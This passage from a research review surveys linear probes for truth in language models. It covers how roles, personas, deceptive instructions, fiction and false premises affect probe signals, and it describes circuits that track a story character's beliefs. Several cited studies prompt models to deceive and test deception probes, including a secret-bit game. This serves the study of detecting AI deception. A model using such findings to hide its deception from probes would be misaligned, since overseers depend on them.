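Sturgeon and colleagues found that a role barely changed the signal, while Lampinen and colleagues found that a role could reverse it. The two studies used different models, conversations and positions for reading the activations. They also trained their probes on different examples, which alone can make a large difference.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested this with three kinds of persona: present-day believers such as flat-earthers, historical figures, and characters from fictional worlds, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They used Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B, and Gemma 3 27B, which Lampinen and colleagues had also used. Each question had a true answer from the ordinary assistant and a false one from the persona. They placed both answers after the same persona prompt so that the prompt would not reveal which answer was false. Many of the eight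 earlier probes failed under this condition.

To find out what the probes were following, the researchers built three tests in which truth conflicts with another property:

| Property | How the test sets it against truth |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Earlier examples reward wrong answers, so another wrong answer becomes more likely |
| The persona's belief | The prompt says that Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so |
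| Compliance | The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]" |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three and separated true answers from the personas' false ones better than any of the others. A signal for real-world truth could therefore still be read from the models while they played a role, even though other probes on the same models tracked what was true for the persona.

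*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) describes a similar reversal in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B when the prompt tells them to deceive, so the same question arises. Jayabahu also tried 14 versions of the secret-bit game prompt on Llama 3.1 8B. Probes refitted for each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. In one version, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986 on the same trials.

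### Fiction and false premises

Fiction complicates the question because a model may have learned facts about a fictional world in training. Ying and colleagues' probes generalized from real facts to fictional ones, but their prompts didn't include a supposition that made the fictional statements true.

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models still call a real fact true after reading 100 untrue statements in the prompt. Some statements came from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and others used invented names. Across 21 models, familiar fiction generally made models abandon fewer real facts than the invented names did, which often made them abandon more than half. So models can often read fiction without giving up real facts. However, the researchers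 also counted "neither true nor false" as abandoning a fact, and a long list of meaningless names may encourage that answer.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that a probe for deception also flagged many harmless examples of fiction writing.

Given a false premise, a model may detect that something is odd and continue anyway. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) found that a model's surprise at a false claim was about the same whether or not the surrounding task discouraged a correction. But surprise measures how improbable the words are, so this result doesn't show that the model represents them as false.

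### Tracking what a character believes

What is true in a story can also differ from what a character believes. In one story used by Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk while Noor isn't looking. Many attention heads in Mistral-7B encoded what was really in the pitcher. A smaller group in the middle layers also encoded what Noor believed, with an accuracy above 80%.

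Zhu and colleagues then steered the heads along a direction for claims that the character believes but that are false in the story. Accuracy on questions about mistaken characters rose from 33% to 66%, while steering along a random direction did not change it. Accuracy on characters who were not mistaken fell from 95% to 85%, so the model may have become somewhat more likely to treat characters as mistaken. But that tendency alone would not explain why the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly rose from 31% to 58%.

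Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps of such a computation, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains:

1. The model marks each character, object and drink as first or second in the story.
2. At each drink, it stores the marks of the character and object that go with it.
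3. At the end of the question, it uses the marks for Carla and the cup to find the mark of the matching drink, "second".
4. It uses that mark to look back at the second drink and retrieve the word "coffee".

To test the last two steps, Prakash and colleagues patched in activations from a story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. After layer 56, patching the final position changed the answer to "tea", so the activation there already contained the word. Between layers 34 and 52, the answer became "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This is expected if the patch carries only the mark "first", because beer is the first drink in the original story. When a story includes a statement that one character can see the other, a further lookup adds what that character has observed.

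This is the closest researchers have come to finding a circuit for truth relative to a character's point of view. There are still few circuit studies of counterfactual conditionals. *Test, then Route* (2026) examines how models carry out if-then rules in a prompt, but following a rule doesn't require supposing that something false is true. The stories about drinks don't require such a supposition either, because the model has no stored fact about what is in Carla's cup. With "If cats were vegetarians", the model would have to keep track of the supposition and also keep its stored facts about what cats eat from determining the answer.
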